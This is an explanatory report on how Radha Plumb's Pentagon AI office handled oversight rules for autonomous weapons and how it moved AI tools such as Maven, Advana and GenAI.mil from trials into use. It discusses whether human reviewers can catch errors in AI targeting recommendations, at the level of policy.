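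The directive requires some autonomous weapons to get approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The 2023 update clarified which weapons need this approval. An official told DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology program, that the update was "a clarification, not a major change". The update also linked the directive to the CDAO's work by requiring projects to show that they have plans to comply with the department's five ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy. Projects can use the 2023 toolkit to show this.

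Plumb did not write the update, which Hicks announced more than a year before Plumb took over the CDAO. In their 2025 article, Plumb and Horowitz described human oversight as one of the Pentagon's guardrails. That is consistent with the directive and does not commit her to requiring a person to approve every strike.

The directive does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines, or systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, the last exclusion covers software that only recommends targets to an officer, who then chooses a weapon and orders the strike. Much of the recent argument about military AI concerns this kind of software. A rule to protect the human decision may have seemed unnecessary here because an officer already makes it.

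### Can a reviewer catch the errors?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that human review is always a real safeguard. She told *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that when a model draws on thousands of pieces of data, a person cannot check them all to see whether its conclusion is wrong. The reviewer sees a recommendation and perhaps a short justification. If the justification is plausible, the reviewer has little reason to reject it, even if it is false.

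This could happen even if no one is careless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 30 are mistakes. Ten officers working ten hours each can review each proposal for six minutes. In that time, they may well notice that the coordinates point to a hospital on the map. They are unlikely to discover that a barracks became a school two years ago if the software and the map on their screens rely on the same outdated database.

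The department's best reply is that it has safeguards besides the reviewer. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and testing under realistic conditions. Operators must have training in what the system can and cannot do, and controls they can readily understand. On this view, the testers find out beforehand how often the system is wrong and in what circumstances. The officer then only has to recognise those circumstances, which might be dusk or data more than a month old, and does not have to redo the analysis. People supervise many machines this way without being able to check each calculation.

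This is a good answer for a system with a stable and well-measured pattern of errors. It is weaker for large language models because, as Plumb herself said in 2026, there is no established way to test their accuracy in the familiar sense. It also requires time for testing, and a model that reaches troops within 30 days of its public release, as Hegseth wants, will not have a long record. Since the directive's rules are for weapons, a program that only recommends targets may not have to meet them. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest for the software that the directive covers least. In the law article *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for a firmer standard of "meaningful human control" over the department's AI and describes the problem as governing "inherently opaque algorithms" in a secretive setting.

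The war in Iran has made the question urgent. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss the war as the first full-scale AI war the United States has fought. Katrina Manson is a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, the program that brought AI into the military's analysis of images and later into its targeting. According to the podcast's introduction, the public largely does not know which decisions the military has automated, how well the AI performs in battle, or whether guardrails can prevent fatal errors. Plumb had left government more than a year before the war, and her successors and the commanders who fought it were responsible for its decisions about AI.

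Knowing how often officers rejected targets the software proposed, and how many of the targets they accepted were mistakes, would do a lot to settle the dispute. A very low rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking, and only the number of mistakes would show which.

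## How did her office move AI tools from trial to use?

Plumb's office tried to speed up adoption by having military users test new tools every three months and by buying data systems separately from the applications that run on them. She left before most of this could produce results. Since then, the Maven Smart System for command and control has spread to every combatant command. Her plan to open Advana, the department's data platform, to many suppliers ended within a year of her departure.

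### From a command's request to a contract

Plumb left most of the inventing to companies, and several parts of the department divided the government's work. As she explained to Allen in the CSIS interview, the research agency DARPA and the services' laboratories work on specifically military ideas. The Defense Innovation Unit looks for commercial products that fill gaps the combatant commands have reported. The CDAO runs the shared systems, and she thought it should rarely pick the applications itself because other people are closer to the users.

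Suppose Indo-Pacific Command tells the CDAO that it needs a tool to show within minutes which of its bases would run short of fuel if it moved a squadron of aircraft. A company that makes fuel-planning software for airlines submits a video about its product through Tradewinds, the CDAO's marketplace for AI tools. If reviewers select the product, it counts as having won a competition, so the department can sign a contract without holding another. Most of the time Tradewinds saves comes from skipping that second competition.

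A company's first contract would probably be for a prototype, under an agreement with more flexible rules than ordinary procurement. The company would then take its software to the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), where logistics officers would try it while engineers sat beside them, fixed problems and tested again. If the prototype met its targets, the company could become eligible for a longer production contract. If other commands wanted the software, the department could buy licences in bulk.

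Allen understood why this would appeal to the officer who made the request. In ordinary Pentagon procurement, he said, an officer who works on a problem helps a "successor's successor", because the product arrives several postings later.

GIDE has had some success. By the time GAO published *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the CDAO had held 12 of these events, using live data on the military's working networks. At one event, it joined two large data systems so that planners could see supply problems while drafting an operation, instead of piecing them together from documents and slides. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that tools demonstrated at another event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. This is the command's own figure, and it doesn't measure how many of the targets were the right ones. GAO also found that the organisers had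 not shared their lessons widely, so other units might spend time on problems already solved elsewhere.

As her remark about the valley of death implies, Plumb did not want every tool to reach the end of this path. She also thought some successful software should have a limited life. The department might fund a tool for three to five years and then replace it with something better, whereas it expects to keep a ship for decades.

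### Open DAGIR: buying the data and the screen separately

Plumb said the department had traditionally bought digital tools as a single package. Officials saw a screen that let commanders make decisions quickly, and they treated the data system behind it as part of the price. If another company then makes a better screen but the first supplier controls access to the data, the department may have to pay for the whole system again.

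In May 2024, a month after she took over, the CDAO announced Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories), which splits the purchase into three layers. The bottom layer, which needs large contracts, is the infrastructure that collects and connects data for a broad purpose such as command and control. The middle layer is department-wide licences for widely used applications, which Plumb compared to a company buying Word or Excel for all its staff. The top layer is new applications, which enter through Tradewinds, GIDE and small, quick contracts. In the invented example, Indo-Pacific Command could replace the fuel software without losing its connection to the fuel records.

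The difficult part is turning "open" into contract terms that a company can understand and the government can enforce. Plumb credited an Army program, Project Linchpin, with working out how to do that. The terms also have to protect the ideas of a small company whose application runs on a larger company's data system.

Officials from several organisations told GAO they were worried about "vendor lock" at the CDAO itself, because it relied on one contractor's AI software in its experiments. GAO did not name the contractor, but it was probably Palantir, since the department had planned to use that company's Maven Smart System in GIDE.

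Ten days before the administration ended, the CDAO (2025) listed what it had done under Open DAGIR. It had created a way for other companies to put their applications on Maven's government-owned data environment, and it was preparing to divide the Advana contract among several suppliers. It was also expanding a system that lets units in the field share data without going through a central headquarters. Plumb said the approach was "paying dividends", but most of the items listed were new arrangements that had not yet produced results. The office promised to provide draft measures of progress the following week. The department does not appear to have formally ended Open DAGIR since then, though it has treated Advana and Maven very differently.

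### The first working version of CJADC2

Plumb's main evidence for testing with users is the first version of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), software to connect the systems that commanders rely on, which predates her time at the CDAO. Hicks told the CDAO to relaunch GIDE in 2022, and in the summer of 2023 she gave it until the end of the year to deliver a "minimum viable capability", as DefenseScoop reported. The team combined several projects run by the services and the CDAO, and tested the result at the eighth GIDE in December, according to Breaking Defense.

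Software companies often release a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that customers can use. Hicks said "capability" instead of "product" because her test was that an operator had to complete a mission with the software. Plumb said the team started with the "kill chain" it wanted to complete, the steps from finding a target to striking it, and then worked out which systems it had to connect.

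Hicks announced the achievement in February 2024 but said she could not reveal where the military would use the system or what it was for (Clark, 2024, *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*). She called it "low latency and extremely reliable" (C4ISRNet, 2024), meaning that data arrives with little delay and the system rarely fails. Outsiders could not check either claim, and without knowing the task, they could not judge how hard the test had been.

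How long the work took depends on when the count starts. Hicks said six months, while Plumb has said both 12 and 18. Six months is about right if counted from Hicks's order in the summer of 2023, but the experiments behind the system had begun earlier.

GAO, whose auditors also reviewed classified documents, was more critical of CJADC2 as a whole. In April 2025 it found that the department still had no framework for guiding investment or tracking progress, although it had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 work in its 2025 budget. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Some of the worst obstacles were outside the CDAO's control, such as secrecy rules that stop officers from sharing data with allies. Plumb's method had worked on selected problems, but the department was still far from connecting its forces.

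### What Task Force Lima found

Generative AI was the next candidate for the method. Hicks had set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO in August 2023 to study the technology. Plumb said the group examined hundreds of tasks, from helping commanders make decisions to managing health records. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* describes many promising uses and four main obstacles.

Language models hallucinate, producing false statements that sound right, and methods for testing them were limited. Computing power was scarce, even for the most advanced pilots. The department's procurement rules suited hardware, which changes slowly, while a generative model needs continuous testing and maintenance.

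The task force recommended more pilots, with testers working inside the pilot teams. It wanted the department to use commercial models where it could and save its research money for military needs that companies were not meeting. Because it worried that employees would type sensitive information into public chatbots, it recommended expanding two secure experimental chatbots the department already had, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. It also called for clearer rules, which is consistent with the work that became the GenAI Toolkit.

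### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

In December 2024 Plumb closed the task force, which she said had finished in 12 months instead of the planned 18. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took over, working with the Defense Innovation Unit and using $100 million from the 2024 and 2025 budgets. The table shows how she planned to spend the money, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments*.

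| Amount | Purpose | Plan at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Grants to small and non-traditional companies | Choose from about 400 initial applications and make awards in mid-January 2025 |
| $35 million | Four pilots of the most advanced models | Start immediately, with two pilots for front-line operations and two for office work |
| $20 million | Four "sandboxes", environments with enough computing power to test new tools | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle run one each, with two ready in January and two by summer |
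| $5 million | Generative AI in GIDE | Commands try tools every quarter and report back |

Plumb would not say when the tools would be in wide use, because that depended on how well they performed. She pointed to CJADC2 as the model for the cell's work, and this time put its development time at nine to 12 months. She had about six weeks left in office, so her successors ran nearly all of the program.

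The department has said little about how the four pilots went and does not appear to have published results. In June 2025 the cell's acting director, Jonathan Elliott, told a conference that chatbots had brought "massive productivity gains", but MeriTalk's report of the speech gave no measurements. Elliott also described work on logistics and on summarising more data than analysts can read, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. CDAO's web page *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, revised after the administration began to use the name "Department of War", still describes the pilots and invites companies to pitch through Tradewinds. The cell evidently outlasted Plumb, but that is not evidence that the pilots worked.

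Much larger deals soon overshadowed the cell. In June 2025 the CDAO signed a $200 million prototype agreement with OpenAI, worth twice the cell's whole budget, with the work due by July 2026. DefenseScoop noted that the announcement did not say what OpenAI would build. In July the CDAO (2025) announced contracts with leading developers of advanced AI. Buying commercial models followed Task Force Lima's advice, but the decision to spend this much on a few large developers was made after Plumb left.

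Khlaaf objected that commercial models are a greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes. In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, she said the department was presenting commercial use as an advantage when it should have assessed the risks. She accepted that some research contracts might not need a risk assessment, but thought contracts meant for "critical national security challenges" did.

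### Advana: one supplier instead of many

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, had held the Advana contract since 2021. Plumb wanted to replace it with contracts open to many companies, worth up to $15 billion over ten years, and the CDAO released a draft solicitation in November 2024. The department cancelled the draft in July 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon halts $15B Advana recompete draft solicitation* (2025). The official notice gave no reason except that the program was "currently on hold", according to DefenseScoop's *Future of Advana data platform unclear* (2025). By then some people who worked on Advana had left the CDAO.

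In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to reorganise Advana into three programs, according to MeriTalk. One, the War Data Platform, provides the shared data layer, and the financial functions return to the comptroller. Giving the data layer its own team is compatible with Open DAGIR.

The purchase that followed fits Plumb's plan less well. On 25 June 2026 the government gave the main integration work to a single company, Accenture Federal Services, in an order worth up to $821 million over five years. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop (*War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny*, 2026) that the award continued the old consulting model under a new name and would slow AI adoption. The Pentagon answered that more than 50 companies had been eligible to compete, and that it would move to fixed prices after the first year. It also said the first order was designed to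 produce measurable results within six months, which would be by late December 2026 if counted from the award.

Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's chief, had already called the platform "quite successful" in June because it took in dozens of new data feeds during the war with Iran. This suggests it can be adapted quickly to commanders' requests. Benjamin Jensen, who studies military AI at CSIS, asked why the department still lacked an integrated set of operational data after so many earlier contracts.

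### GenAI.mil

Launching GenAI.mil, a website where the department's roughly three million personnel can use commercial AI models, was a new decision. The site opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Holland & Knight's summary of Hegseth's January strategy lists it as a priority project. The department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude until the dispute over the company's restrictions. A federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic was "illegal and baseless".

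The site does for everyone what Task Force Lima wanted to do with NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. But the task force had recommended pilots to understand the technology's limits "before enterprise-wide deployment". The results of those pilots haven't been published, so outsiders can't tell how much the pilots contributed to the launch.

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said it had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million people on GenAI.mil by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September the number had reached 1.7 million, more than half the workforce, according to Fortune (2026).

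These are probably not daily users, although The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described them that way. In its June announcement, the CDAO said that over 1.6 million people "have used" the site, which includes anyone who tried it once. It also said they had entered tens of millions of prompts in six months. Even 90 million prompts would average only 56 per person, or about two a week, and 20 million would average about one every two weeks, though some people may use it all day.

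The CDAO also said that GenAI.mil had cut the time needed for many tasks "from months to days". It did not say which tasks, or whether anyone had checked the quality of the work.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven is the clearest continuation of Plumb's work, though the department launched it in 2017, long before her time. Palantir's Maven Smart System now shows many kinds of data on one map. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Stanley clicked on an object to record it as a detection and pass it into a workflow. The software then proposed courses of action and helped identify the best weapon or unit for the strike. Stanley said the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

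In May 2024, Plumb's second month in office, the department signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System. The contract was meant to bring Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. Plumb described the deal as the data layer of Open DAGIR for command and control. A year later her successors raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By then Maven had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was using the system by March 2026. In September a Pentagon official put the number of users above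 100,000, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make the system a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the budget and a place in the department's five-year plans. Projects in the valley of death lack this kind of lasting support. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reported that Feinberg also called AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of CJADC2.

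Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks Maven is growing "because people like it". That supports Plumb's view that users' experience drives adoption. But Probasco also thinks Maven grew so fast because it had very little formal structure, and she wonders whether its new status will stifle innovation.

Concern about depending on one supplier has grown with the system. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir's product becomes the platform for all command and control, it "would lock them in for a decade". Plumb's answer was the route for other companies' applications. A good test of that route would be how many of those applications officers use and whether the government could move its data to a competitor at a reasonable cost.

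User numbers also can't show whether officers make better decisions with Maven. Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". When reporters asked the commands whether the change might disrupt their operations, Northern Command and Transportation Command said they had no concerns, and most of the others declined to comment or referred the question to the Pentagon. The Pentagon refused to answer, citing operational security, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).
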